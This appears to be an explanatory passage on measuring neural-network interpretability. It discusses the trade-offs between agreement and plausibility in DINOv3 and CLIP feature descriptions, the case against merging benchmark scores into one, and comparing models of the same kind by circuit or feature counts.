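When no network scores best on every measure, researchers can report all the scores side by side. People agreed more about DINOv3's features than about CLIP's, but their descriptions of CLIP's features were more plausible. A team that needs to use the same names for features might therefore choose DINOv3, while someone who needs accurate descriptions of individual features might choose CLIP. Karvonen and colleagues recommend against merging their benchmark's scores into one, because the weights would be arbitrary and the combined score would hide such trade-offs.

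Comparing models of the same kind can be fair even when comparing different kinds isn't. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) compares linear models with each other by the number of nonzero coefficients, and decision trees with each other by the number of nodes, but doesn't rank the interpretability of different kinds of model. Researchers could similarly compare networks of one design by the number of parts in a circuit or the number of features a replacement needs. But each connection carries more numbers in a wider network, so two networks with equal counts can still take different amounts of work to understand.
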